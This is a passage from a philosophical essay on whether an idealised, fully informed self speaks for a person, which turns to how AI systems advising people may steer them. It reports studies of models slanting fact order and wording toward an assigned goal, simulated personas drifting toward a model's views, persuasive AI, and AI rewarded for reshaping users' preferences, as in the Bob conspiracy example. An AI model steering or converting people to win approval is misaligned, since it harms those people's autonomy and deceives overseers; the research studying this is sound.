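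When the members can't reach a compromise, the result may depend on the voting rule. Suppose that 100 informed Ruths are choosing between having a child, moving abroad without one, and staying in her job without one:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Child | Move abroad | Stay |
| 35 | Stay | Move abroad | Child |
| 25 | Move abroad | Stay | Child |

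If the option with the most first choices wins, Ruth should have a child. If the parliament drops the option with the fewest first choices and votes again, staying beats having a child by 60 to 40. If the parliament compares the options two at a time, moving abroad beats having a child by 60 to 40 and staying by 65 to 35. Each option wins under one of the three voting rules, even though the members' preferences are the same in all three cases.

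None of these rules accounts for how strongly the members feel. A rule that did would need a common scale for their preferences, and finding one was already one of the difficulties with having too many voices.

The designer also has to decide which simulated Ruths get a seat. If ten of them had children and differed only in which street they lived on, giving each a vote would count almost the same life ten times, but having them share one vote requires a view about which differences matter. The designer has to choose the starting times too, and a parliament drawn mostly from Ruth's twenties might vote quite differently from one drawn from her sixties.

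The members could vote on the rules, but they would need a rule for that vote too. Yudkowsky faces a similar problem with CEV, which is supposed to work out what procedure people would prefer over CEV. He accepts that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, each best by its own standard. This doesn't worry him much, as long as we end up in what he calls a "Nice Place to Live". That is sensible if all the possible results are good, but to know whether they are, someone has to judge them by a standard that doesn't come from any one of the procedures.

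## Does a superintelligently informed version of me speak for me?

Suppose every route to full information led Ruth to the same preference, and an AI correctly predicted that her fully informed self would want her to have a child. The real Ruth, still inclined not to, could accept the prediction and ask why it should settle anything for her. Her question is about authority, meaning whether a hypothetical self's preferences determine what should be done for the real person.

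Ron has good reason to listen to an informed version of himself about pneumonia, because they both want him to get well. But if an informed self wants things that serve none of the real person's present aims, that person needs some other reason to defer to it.

### Goods that leave a person cold

Railton held that whatever is good for a person must connect with something they would find compelling or attractive. He thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose otherwise. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* gives the example of Ann, who finds her job tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative, and whose religion only makes her feel ashamed. It would be odd to insist that work, family and religion are good in themselves for Ann, even though they may be good for most people.

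The condition can be read more or less strictly. On a strict reading, something is good for a person only if they value that very thing, or would in suitable conditions. Fanciullo objects that babies and cats can't value anything in this sense, though health is surely good for them. The strict reading also implies, Fanciullo argues, that someone who spent their whole life happily eating, dancing and reading, but never valued enjoyment, would be no better off than a person staring blankly at a wall. Fanciullo suggests that the person needs only some positive feeling connected with the thing. Ann has no such feeling about her job.

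Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, separates several requirements that philosophers often treat as one, including that a good must not leave the person indifferent and that the person has the authority to say what is good for them. Alwood argues that people can be alienated from their own good. His example is John, who is convinced that nothing benefits him unless it brings him closer to God. When John gets something ordinary that he wanted, he insists that it didn't benefit him. Anyone who thinks that satisfying desires is good for people will say that John has benefited without knowing it.

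Sarch (2010), in *Internalism about a person's good*, rejects even the modest idea that something is good in itself for a person only if they can care about it. He argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it works, and that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with what she considers its best version. If Sarch is right, Ruth can't dismiss her informed self just because she could never care about the same things. But this wouldn't give the informed self any authority. If things can be good for Ruth whether or not she could care about them, there is less reason to consult any version of her.

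Motherhood would probably meet Fanciullo's requirement, because Ruth would almost certainly love a daughter. Ruth's current life also meets it, because she enjoys that life. So the requirement rules out lives like Ann's, but Ruth can't use it to decide whether to follow her informed self.

### An advisor who cares about other things

Rosati first argued that a fully informed advisor might have no authority even if it existed, and then that it couldn't exist. A person's good has to connect with what that person cares about, and the advisor may care about other things. Norlin describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor has to empathise with her friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and so will probably want her to stop. But if the woman herself has no empathy, what her advisor wants may not move her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate,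 and who doesn't have to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to.

In a passage that Noggle quotes, the philosopher Mark Johnston says that a person who learns how an ideal observer's evaluation differs from their own may reply "So what?" without showing any contempt for reason or value.

Railton's version can handle the pie example. His advisor considers what to want if he were in the real person's place, and in the place of someone who hates chocolate, he would order something else. It is less clear whether this helps with the empathy example. The advisor might want the woman to be gentler, even knowing she would see no point in it, because unlike her, he cares about her friends.

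Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted for them. That seems right if the advisors' authority depends on what people care about, but then their authority will vary from person to person. One person might be very curious about what their informed self would want, while another might find the idea silly. Most people would probably take some notice, especially if they already doubted their own decision.

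Rosati also argued that full-information theories identify a person with their current motives, and so can't properly address the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that those motives include personal ideals. This works if the blunt woman already wishes she were kinder, but not if she is proud of her bluntness and thinks her friends need to hear the truth. Beaulieu could say that becoming more empathetic would benefit her anyway, but the theory is supposed to tell us what benefits her, so we can't defend it by assuming an answer.

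Sobel's answer to Enoch suggests a better test, which is whether the person's own motives would respond to a more accurate understanding of the options. If someone has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would like it, a preference for it passes, because it suits the palate they already have. The advisor's concern for the blunt woman's friends doesn't pass so easily, because the advisor needed a new capacity for feeling to have it.

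Noggle draws a similar line between central and peripheral concerns. He can imagine a series of events that would turn him into a Jesuit monk or a neo-Nazi. He would still be the same person for official purposes, such as holding a passport, but he couldn't identify with the neo-Nazi, whose deepest concerns are opposed to his own. He therefore wouldn't consult the neo-Nazi about his own good, however well informed the neo-Nazi was. Noggle would correct only the more peripheral desires, because that brings them into line with what the person cares about most.

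This gives Enoch what he had asked for, a reason for idealising that doesn't depend on detecting an independent truth. It works less well when someone's central values conflict. Noggle takes an example from Rosati, a man he calls Randy, who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness and has memorised one of her books. Randy is also lonely and would very much like to have friends, but other people find him rude and dogmatic. He can't settle whether to give up the philosophy by correcting his peripheral desires.

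Noggle compares this sort of question to deciding what game to play. Knowing a good move in draughts doesn't help someone who is playing chess, and knowing a good move in chess doesn't tell them whether they should be playing it. He allows that many questions fall in between, since there is no sharp line between the centre of a person's values and the edge. Ruth's question is probably one of these, because independence is important to her but she might not regard losing some of it as becoming a different person.

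### Better off dead

An advisor might share all of the real person's concerns and still be a poor judge of their life. Sobel's 1994 article raised the possibility that an advisor who had experienced something close to perfection would consider the real person so limited as to be better off dead. crazy88 and the co-author compare this to how we might see our own lives after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might be unable to judge such a life fairly because we would keep comparing it with our earlier one.

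Suppose that a life scores above 0 if it is worth living, that Ruth's life scores 60, and that her advisor's scores 10,000. The advisor would lose 9,940 points by becoming Ruth, which might well seem worse than death. But Ruth never had those points to lose, and her life is still worth living. The objection is that the advisor may be judging the size of the drop instead of how good Ruth's life is. Railton encourages this mistake by asking the advisor to imagine being in Ruth's position.

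*Against utilitarianism* dismisses the idea as obvious anthropomorphism. A mind can indeed know more without feeling contempt. An advisor who knew exactly how much Ruth enjoys a free evening might be quite protective of her life. The same discussion mentions Stephen Campbell's suggestion that an advisor who didn't appreciate ordinary lives at first might learn to after experiencing enough of them.

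But Sobel's objection works even if advisors would not usually be contemptuous. If Ruth's good is by definition whatever her advisor wants for her, a single advisor who wrongly wanted her dead would be a counterexample. We could rule such advisors out, but only by relying on our own view that her life is worth living. crazy88 and the co-author doubt that a parliament of simulated selves would solve the problem, presumably because its members could all share the bias. Substitution avoids the problem more easily, since the AI adds facts to a model of Ruth's decision without creating a superior Ruth who might look down on her.

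### Galaxy Joe

The advisors considered so far want things that the real person can at least understand, but a thought experiment from the literature on idealised values describes one who doesn't. In it, a man called Joe could hold full information only if he had an optimally efficient brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" shows the ordinary Joe the world that galaxy Joe would most like to create. Light bounces around in enormously complicated patterns between tiny machines that work something like mirrors. The machines are computing something for which ordinary Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says it is a little like happiness, tries comparing it to abstract jazz, and admits that he can't explain its appeal. When ordinary Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

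Joe can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He can see what is good about the puppies, but Galaxy Joe tells him gravely that choosing them would be a terrible mistake.

Everything Joe can observe fits two explanations. Galaxy Joe may have found something precious that Joe is too limited to appreciate, or the process that enlarged Galaxy Joe's mind may have replaced Joe's values, so that he is now an alien who happened to start out as Joe. Asking whether Joe and Galaxy Joe are the same person doesn't help much. Noggle would reject the neo-Nazi's advice even if he and the neo-Nazi were the same person, and Ron takes advice from his doctor, who is clearly someone else.

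We can also imagine galaxy-sized minds that started out as ants or dogs. Suppose Fido is old and ill, and his owner is deciding whether to have the vet end his life. It would be strange for her to ask what Fido would want if he had full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Such a mind would retain very little of Fido, and many different minds would have an equally good claim to be the informed Fido. A sensible owner asks the vet how the illness will develop and thinks about what Fido enjoys and what hurts him. She combines her own knowledge of the world with Fido's actual likes and dislikes, which is much closer to substitution.

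People differ from dogs in ways that may matter. Unlike Fido, Ruth understands the idea of being better informed, can want it for herself, and can check some of the early steps. But at some point she can no longer understand the steps either, and beyond that point her position is not very different from Fido's.

For this reason, Joe might do better to trust a less impressive version of himself. He could imagine himself as a ghost that can travel anywhere in space and time, has endless patience, and can watch how each of his choices would turn out. The ghost is no cleverer than Joe and can't alter its own mind. It knows far more than he does but has no concepts he couldn't learn. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would have good reason to listen.

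### If Joe really understood

Galaxy Joe could reply that Joe hesitates only because he doesn't understand the machines, and that he would agree if he did. We often accept this kind of argument. For example, a small child may see no point in learning to read, but parents reasonably expect the child to be glad of it later.

Whether the reply works depends on how much Joe would have to change to understand. If an explanation were enough and left him otherwise unchanged, his agreement would be good evidence that the machines serve something he already cares about, as butter pecan ice cream does. But galaxy Joe has said that no explanation would work. Joe would need new concepts, a vastly bigger mind, and perhaps new feelings. By the time he agreed, he would have become galaxy Joe, whose view we already knew, so his agreement would add no evidence.

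The reply also assumes that the agreement comes from the understanding. Suppose we enlarged Joe's mind in 100 different ways, and each resulting mind understood the machines perfectly. If all 100 wanted to build them, Joe would have some reason to think that the appeal comes from the machines themselves. If 50 preferred the puppies, he could no longer say that he would agree if he understood, because his agreement would also depend on which sort of mind he became. Galaxy Joe has given him no reason to prefer the sort that agrees.

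The child learning to read is in a better position. Millions of people have learned to read, and they can explain much of what they gained by pointing to stories the child already enjoys. Parents are also entitled to make some decisions for their child that they would not be entitled to make for another adult.

The argument "you would agree if you really understood" is strong when the person could come to understand and still be recognisably themselves, but much weaker when understanding would require them to become the superintelligent advisor. Most of the interesting cases are in between, and to judge those we need a way to choose which improved version of the person to consult.

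### An idealisation that would suit anyone

It would be convenient if one method of idealising were correct for everybody, whatever they thought of it. Imagine a robot whose programmers wrote its goal, making paperclips, in one place in its code. We could give the robot more knowledge and intelligence and check that the goal hadn't changed. The improved robot would then speak for the original with complete authority. But we could already read the original's goal in its code, so we would need the improved robot only for advice about how to make more paperclips.

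Human brains don't seem to have a place like this. Our beliefs, habits, feelings and values are tangled together and often conflict. The idealisation therefore has to produce a coherent set of final preferences, with nothing already written down to check them against. A blow to the head or a rewired brain could also produce a coherent set, so we need a reason to trust one process over another.

Full information is the most plausible candidate. A person who has every fact need not put off deciding in case they learn something new. This is an advantage, but it doesn't explain why the informed self's preferences should bind someone else.

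Some people also don't want to know everything. A man who has built his life around his faith, for example, might deliberately avoid books that could shake it. An idealisation that gives him every fact overrides this preference before taking any of his others into account. Overriding it may be right, but that doesn't follow from the facts alone.

The facts don't justify requiring the idealised self to be calm, either. Calm seems right for Ernesto under his boulder mainly because we think he ought to survive. But someone in a miserable marriage might find the courage to leave only when angry, and talk themselves out of it when calm. We can't say which mood gives the better answer without a view on whether they should leave.

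### Idealising people as they wish

A natural alternative is to let each person decide how they should be idealised. Ernesto would probably say he trusts his calm self more than his terrified one, and the believer could ask for an idealisation that doesn't change his faith. CEV does something like this when it extrapolates people towards who they wished they were.

But people's wishes about how to improve can conflict as much as their other wishes. Ruth may want to be more adventurous and also more content with what she has. She can't resolve this by her preferred method if she is also torn between methods. Her answer might also depend on what she had recently read, or even eaten.

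This approach also gives a person's views about idealisation more power than their other values, and it isn't obvious why. Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism is a desire about a desire, but that alone doesn't make it more important than the desire it is about. Someone might love painting but wish they didn't, because their father taught them that art is for idle people. It would be a pity if their idealised self had no interest in painting.

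Finally, a person could be wrong about which idealisation to use. Suppose Ruth decides to trust whatever she would think after a year of writing down her principles and making them consistent. She then learns that this would lead her to give up her closest friendship, because the friendship conflicts with her principle of treating everyone equally. Most of us would see this as a reason to doubt the method. But if her choice of method settles what is good for her, she can't object to the result.

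### Asking an improved self how to improve

If Ruth's present self can choose the wrong method, it would be circular to use the one she would choose if she were better informed and more thoughtful. To find out what she would choose then, we first have to say how to make her better informed and more thoughtful, which is the question we were trying to answer.

We could escape the circle by looking for a method that people endorse after going through it, but this test is far too easy to pass. A machine that brainwashed people into caring only about paperclips would pass, because afterwards they would think it had shown them what matters. A machine that did the same with bricks would also pass, though neither outcome has anything to do with what those people cared about before.

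Approval from outside would be more impressive. We could require ten copies of Ruth to think about each step for 1,000 years before an improved Ruth takes it. But the ten copies could make a mistake, so perhaps there should be 100 copies, or another group to check their work. Whatever limit we set, a slightly more careful procedure is always possible. This is a problem if the procedure is supposed to *define* what is good for Ruth, because then there is no prior answer for the checking to get closer to, and no obvious place to stop. If we only want good advice, we can stop when further checking isn't worth the trouble.

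These difficulties would be less serious if all reasonable procedures led to the same result. Even then, Ruth could ask why she should accept it. Someone might learn that every version of their idealised self would turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. That would be alarming, but they wouldn't have to do what those selves want.

### Deciding whom to listen to

Some subjectivists conclude that hypothetical selves have whatever authority a person chooses to give them. On this view, the fact that Ruth would want a child if she were fully informed may be very interesting, but she still has to decide what to do about it. She can treat her informed self like a wise friend whom she trusts more on some subjects than on others.

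There is a good argument that someone eventually has to choose without consulting a better-informed self. Suppose Ruth believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then she gets full information. Her belief now implies that she should do whatever a fully informed Ruth would do, but she is the fully informed Ruth, and she hasn't decided yet. If she can decide without consulting a further self, we need a reason why the ordinary Ruth can't. Theories based on desire partly avoid this problem, because the informed Ruth might simply find that she wants a child. But she would still need to decide what to do if she found that she wanted two incompatible things.

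Ruth can still make instrumental mistakes on this view. If she refuses to listen to anyone who has read her employment contract, her informed self seems to have no authority over the matter, which raises the worry that she can't go wrong. But she wants to know how much leave she would get, and she is wrong about it, so she has a reason to listen whether or not she grants anyone authority.

It is harder to say whether she could be wrong about what she wants for its own sake. If her choice creates the standard, choosing might seem no better than tossing a coin. Defenders can reply that people making such choices don't feel indifferent, as they would between two identical tins of soup. But that doesn't show that the choice is a good one, and the view doesn't yet fully explain how such a choice differs from a coin toss.

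The view explains why people might reasonably differ in how far they defer to a well-informed version of themselves. Someone with no settled opinion about having children has little to lose by deferring, but someone who has cared about a cause for thirty years could lose a great deal if a procedure they barely understand leads them to abandon it.

### A pill that changes what someone values

Arbital's account of rightness gives the present self a different kind of authority. On this account, what you now mean by "right" is the output of a fixed logical function. The function starts from your current values and takes account of the arguments that might change your mind and your own standards for which arguments are valid. So if someone offers you a pill that will make you believe it is right to murder children in secret, you shouldn't conclude that the murders will be fine once you have taken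 it. The pill would make your future self follow a different function, but it wouldn't change the output of this one.

Arbital compares judging what is right to counting apples. If there are six apples on a table, a pill that makes you think there are seven doesn't add an apple. Your brain does the counting, sometimes badly, but the answer doesn't depend on your brain. A superintelligence could still tell you the answer by working out what you would conclude if you counted perfectly. In the same way, if a trustworthy AI tells you that after much thought you wouldn't want to eat cows, you have learned something about whether it is right to eat them.

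This explains why the brainwashed paperclip enthusiasts' approval is worthless. They have started asking a different question about what matters, rather than discovering that paperclips matter in the sense their earlier selves cared about. Galaxy Joe could also be answering a different question from Joe's, in which case his intelligence is irrelevant. But if he has worked out the answer to Joe's question, Joe should listen.

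It also means that Ruth can be wrong about what she should do without her informed self having any power over her. The informed Ruth would be like a better calculator. Ruth may still sensibly wonder whether the result is really good. Arbital allows for this, since the connection between goodness and the function might take a long time to see.

It is hard to know whether Ruth has a definite function. Someone who miscounts still has a procedure that we can describe exactly, and other people can check their answer. But Ruth's standards for a valid argument may be vague or conflicting. She would certainly reject a pill that made her want a child, and she would accept a correction about her maternity leave. But she may have no standard for deciding whether thirty years of loving a daughter would be more like the correction or the pill.

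Arbital's account therefore depends on a person's present values already determining the answer, even though nobody has worked it out. The more existentialist view doubts that they do. They may well do so for murdering children, since it is hard to imagine any argument for it that Ruth would accept. But if her present values don't determine her answer about having a child, the AI can't discover it by running the function for longer, because she hasn't yet settled which function it is.

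## When does informing a person become steering them?

If Ruth's present values don't determine whether she would want a child, an AI that has to give her an answer will get part of it from somewhere else, most likely from its own idea of what would be good for her. *Drift* occurs when a person's idealised preferences move away from that person and towards the values of the AI or its designers. It can happen even if the AI never lies and doesn't want to influence anyone. An AI that tells Ruth only true things still has to choose which ones to tell her and how to present them. It also has to judge which of her reactions show insight and which show bias, and guess at reactions it has never seen.

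### Two accurate briefings

Suppose eight facts bear on Ruth's decision about whether to have a child, and we know how far each would move her. Facts that would move her towards having a child get positive numbers, and facts that would move her away get negative ones. She starts at −1, slightly against.

| Fact | Effect on Ruth |
|---|---|
| Her leave would be six months, not six weeks | +4 |
| Her father would look after the child two days a week | +3 |
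| The nursery near her office has places | +1 |
| There is a good school on her street | +1 |
| Colleagues who took long leave waited years for promotion | −4 |
| Most parents she knows slept badly for two years | −3 |
| She would lose the spare room she uses as a study | −1 |
| Holidays would cost more once the child was at school | −1 |

A briefing on the leave, her father's help, the spare room and the holidays moves her to +4, and she wants a child. A different briefing, on the nursery, the school, the promotions and the lost sleep, moves her to −6, and she is firmly against it. If she hears all eight facts, they cancel out and she stays at −1.

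Both briefings are accurate, rely entirely on Ruth's own values, and look balanced, with two facts on each side. If the AI predicted her informed preference from either briefing and then checked by telling her its four facts, she would confirm the prediction. Of the 36 ways to pick two facts for and two against, nine would leave her wanting a child, 23 would leave her against it, and four would leave her exactly undecided.

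With eight facts, the AI can tell her everything. A real decision involves thousands, so the AI has to stop somewhere, and there is no neutral test of which facts are relevant. An AI that slightly favoured parenthood might just think the length of her leave was more worth mentioning than her colleagues' promotions. The example also assumes that the facts' effects add up, whatever the order, and the AI's choices matter even more if they don't.

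### The same facts in a different order

Even when the facts are fixed, the AI has to arrange and describe them. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested whether language models do this differently when they have a goal. It used 160 invented scenarios in areas such as finance, healthcare and education, each with a person facing a decision and three facts in favour and three against. A model summarised the facts for that person twice. The first time, its instructions only asked for a summary. The second time, they also gave it a job at an institution that wanted a particular result, such as higher enrolment, but didn't tell it how to get that result or ask it to mislead anyone.

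The 12 model set-ups mostly responded by changing the order and wording of the facts, and seldom left out unfavourable ones. Even in the worst case, the bias in selection came to about one fact in every ten summaries. With one version of DeepSeek v4, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by 17 percentage points. All 12 also worded the facts to suit the goal better, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

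Giannouris and colleagues scored the summaries but didn't measure whether readers would have decided differently. Six facts also fit easily into a summary, so there was little need to leave any out. Selection would probably matter more with 600. The comparison can reveal only the bias that the goal adds. If a model already favoured parenthood without being given a goal, both of its summaries would lean the same way and the test would find no difference.

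### Insight, bias and guesswork

Suppose Ruth is close to tears when she holds a friend's baby and feels dread when she reads about childbirth. An AI could take the tears as a sign of what she really wants and the dread as a passing fear. It could also take the tears as sentimentality and the dread as a realistic response to the facts. Her behaviour fits both accounts, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave, so the AI may rely on its own view of a good life to decide which reaction to treat as a mistake.

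The AI also has to predict reactions for which it has no evidence, such as how Ruth would feel after thinking about the question for ten years. Experiments with simulated people give some idea of how language models fill such gaps. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes political debates in which one model played a Republican, a Democrat and a "default" participant with no assigned politics, whose opinions represented the model's own. Each participant repeatedly rated its views from 0 to 10. When the default participant leaned to one side, the partisan on the other side shifted a lot towards that side. When it had no leaning, the two partisans tended to meet in the middle. The partisans drifted towards the model's own opinion even when the default participant wasn't there to argue for it.

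*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) followed this up by varying the model, the gender of the simulated people and the political make-up of the group. With several models, including Llama and Gemma, the simulated Republicans gradually moved towards the neutral position, while the Democrats and neutral participants stayed roughly where they were.

A simulated Republican who changes their mind may still be a good simulation. Real Republicans changed their minds a great deal at the deliberative poll in Dallas, but so did real Democrats. To distinguish drift from realistic learning, researchers would have to compare simulated people with real ones who had heard the same arguments.

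A slight pull towards the model's opinion could also build up over time. Imagine that Ruth rates having a child at 3 out of 10, that the AI's own leaning is 8, and that each simulated year of reflection closes a tenth of the remaining gap. Her rating passes 5 in the fifth year and reaches 7.4 after 20. The AI would report that Ruth would want a child if she thought about it for long enough, but most of that result would come from the AI's own leaning. A woman who started at 0 would reach 7.0 over the same period. So if an AI finds that very different people would agree after long reflection, they might have drifted towards the AI's opinion rather than reached a shared answer.

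### Facts are persuasive

AI systems seem to change people's opinions mainly by giving them facts, so they may steer people without using tricks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

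The models used one of eight strategies, such as telling stories or reframing the issue in moral terms. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point on average. About a month later, people who had talked to GPT-4o still showed around 40 per cent of the original effect.

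The conversations with the most claims also tended to be less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o only 62 per cent were accurate when it concentrated on giving information, compared with 78 per cent when it used other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points and make nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurately. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, though, because one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. A rule against false claims would therefore make such systems more accurate, but perhaps not much less persuasive.

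Listeners don't reliably notice when informing becomes steering. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had three weeks to prepare. AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters they had coached. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Ruth's sense that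 a conversation had informed her would therefore be weak evidence that it had.

People can learn which advisors to trust if they find out afterwards whether the advice was right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked people questions about science, logic and probability, then had an AI discuss five of them with each person. In the first four discussions, some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each discussion, they later followed the reliable assistants 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 21 per cent. When they didn't see it, they followed the reliable assistants 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable ones 48 per cent.

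Ruth can get this sort of feedback about her leave by reading her contract, but nobody can show her the correct answer about what she would want if she were fully informed. On that question, she is like the people who never found out that their assistant was always wrong.

The things that move someone to act may also differ from those that change their mind. In the second experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. Drawing on all the strategies at once worked best. An AI that inferred people's informed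 preferences from what they did after talking to it would count these signatures as informed preferences, even where information had little to do with them.

### Where to draw the line

The simplest test of whether the AI is informing someone or manipulating them is whether its statements are true, but both of Ruth's briefings pass. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading public messages, uses a stricter test. A message is misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence and context warrant, so selective presentation can make a message misleading even if every statement in it is true. This test works well for questions like how likely Ruth is to be promoted. It is harder to apply to whether she should want a child, because the evidence doesn't warrant any particular answer until someone has decided how much each fact should matter.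 We can say that Ruth's first briefing misled her, but only because we have a complete list of facts and know how far each would move her.

Another test is whether the method would have worked for any conclusion. If a speaker can convince an audience of anything, their agreement is no evidence that he is right. AI persuasion does badly on this test. In the 2025 experiments, the models argued for whichever side the researchers assigned them on a politically balanced set of issues. Jones and colleagues found that assistants had an advantage in arguing for true answers only when people were already confident in their own answers.

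But many ordinary attachments fail the test too. People who love their home town would have loved a different one if they had grown up there, and Ruth would love whichever daughter she had. We don't normally call this brainwashing. The usual reason for distrusting the speaker is that his method leads to falsehoods as easily as to truths. If there is no independent truth about what Ruth should value, that reason doesn't apply.

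The test can also miss real manipulation. Imagine a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists. It contains no false statements or mistakes in logic, and it works because of what it says, so a different message wouldn't have the same effect. Before reading it, an altruist who learns of this effect might regard the book as a kind of brainwashing, but afterward they would say it had shown them a better way to live. The test can't settle which judgment is right, and neither can checking the book's facts, since none of them are false.

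The experience machine is a harder case. Suppose it produces intense bliss, and people who try it come to believe that this bliss is the best thing in life. They do so because the machine strongly rewards their brains, but travel, good food and falling in love also reward the brain, though less strongly. Someone who now cares more about friendship and achievement has to decide whether full information includes a session in the machine. If it does, their informed preference may be to stay there, but if it doesn't, the AI has left out a fact about what one of their options is like. Leaving it out seems right to many people, probably because they already think life in the machine would be bad.

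A third test is whether the person would have approved of the method beforehand. The altruist would refuse to read the novel, and Ruth would want to be shown the contract. This test gives weight to the person as they are now, so it limits drift better than the other two, but it also protects their mistakes. Someone raised in a sect might refuse every book that could show them what was wrong with the sect, and an AI that respected the refusal would never find out what they would want if informed.

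To ask for approval, the AI must also describe the method, and it can do so in different ways. "Would you like to read a book that has changed many people's lives?" and "Would you like to read a book that will make you selfish?" could both describe the novel accurately. People may also be too willing to approve. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisors 83 per cent of the time and human advisors 65 per cent.

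Showing Ruth her contract passes all three tests. What it says is true, it couldn't have convinced her that her leave was six weeks, and she would want to see it. An AI that did only what passed all three would be fairly safe from drift, but it would mostly correct instrumental mistakes. It could say little about whether motherhood would change what Ruth wants for its own sake, or whether that change would be an improvement.

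### An incentive to change what people want

An AI might also steer people because its designers have given it a reason to. If they reward it for satisfying people's preferences, it can do better by satisfying them more often or by replacing them with preferences that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the problem mathematically. Let $m_t$ be a person's state of mind at step *t*, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Let $V(a_t, m_t)$ be the score that the person in that state would give to the AI's action $a_t$ and its result. An AI that tries to please the person at every moment over *H* steps maximises the total

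$$V(a_1, m_1) + V(a_2, m_2) + \dots + V(a_H, m_H)$$

The AI's actions can change the person's later states of mind. In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first and scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. Doing nothing scores 0. Showing him the theories at every step therefore totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, and 800 over ten. The AI converts Bob only because this maximises his total approval.

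The obvious remedy is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences. This protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he already believes in the conspiracies, the AI will keep him believing them and will persuade him again if he begins to doubt. It can also make people miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He becomes a poet and hates it, but an AI that went by his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write.

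They also compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to judging everything by the person's final state of mind. People rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can get a higher rating by winning them over, whether through good evidence, flattery or leaving out something awkward. Making the AI look only one step ahead doesn't reliably help, because a recommendation system optimized only for the next click is still rewarded for showing people clickbait.

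Informed preferences don't depend on what a person happens to want at any given moment, but using them as the target doesn't by itself prevent steering. Carroll and colleagues class CEV among proposals that judge everything by one privileged set of preferences. They accept that this works if the designers choose a good set, but add that choosing it requires a judgement about values. It also matters whether the AI can influence the standard it has to meet. Suppose an AI could satisfy a preference for no child 95 per cent of the time and a preference for a child 60 per cent of the time, because pregnancy is uncertain. If its reward depends on satisfying whatever Ruth wants after a briefing, and it writes the briefing, it can expect more reward from one that puts her off having a child.

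Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI and find problems with all of them. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as the result of doing nothing. This stops the AI from converting Bob, but it also rules out every other action. It would probably let the AI tell Ruth how long her leave is, but it would seldom allow anything that the mother and the childless woman would disagree about.

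### What happens in ordinary conversations

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked instead at what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic, had Claude classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for the risk that a conversation might give someone false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act in ways that don't fit their values.

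Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 per cent. There, the AI sometimes told people that their partner was "toxic" or that they must leave the relationship, without asking what they wanted from it.

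Most of these figures describe what a conversation could lead to, because the researchers could seldom see what people did next. They found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent. For example, some users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had written, then expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me".

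Sharma and colleagues found no cases in which someone's value judgements had clearly become distorted. They warn against taking this as good news, since their method could detect such a case only if the person said so in the same conversation. Someone whose values had drifted towards the AI's might never regret it, and would probably describe the change as learning something. The method is least able to detect drift in values, which is the kind that matters most for informed preferences.

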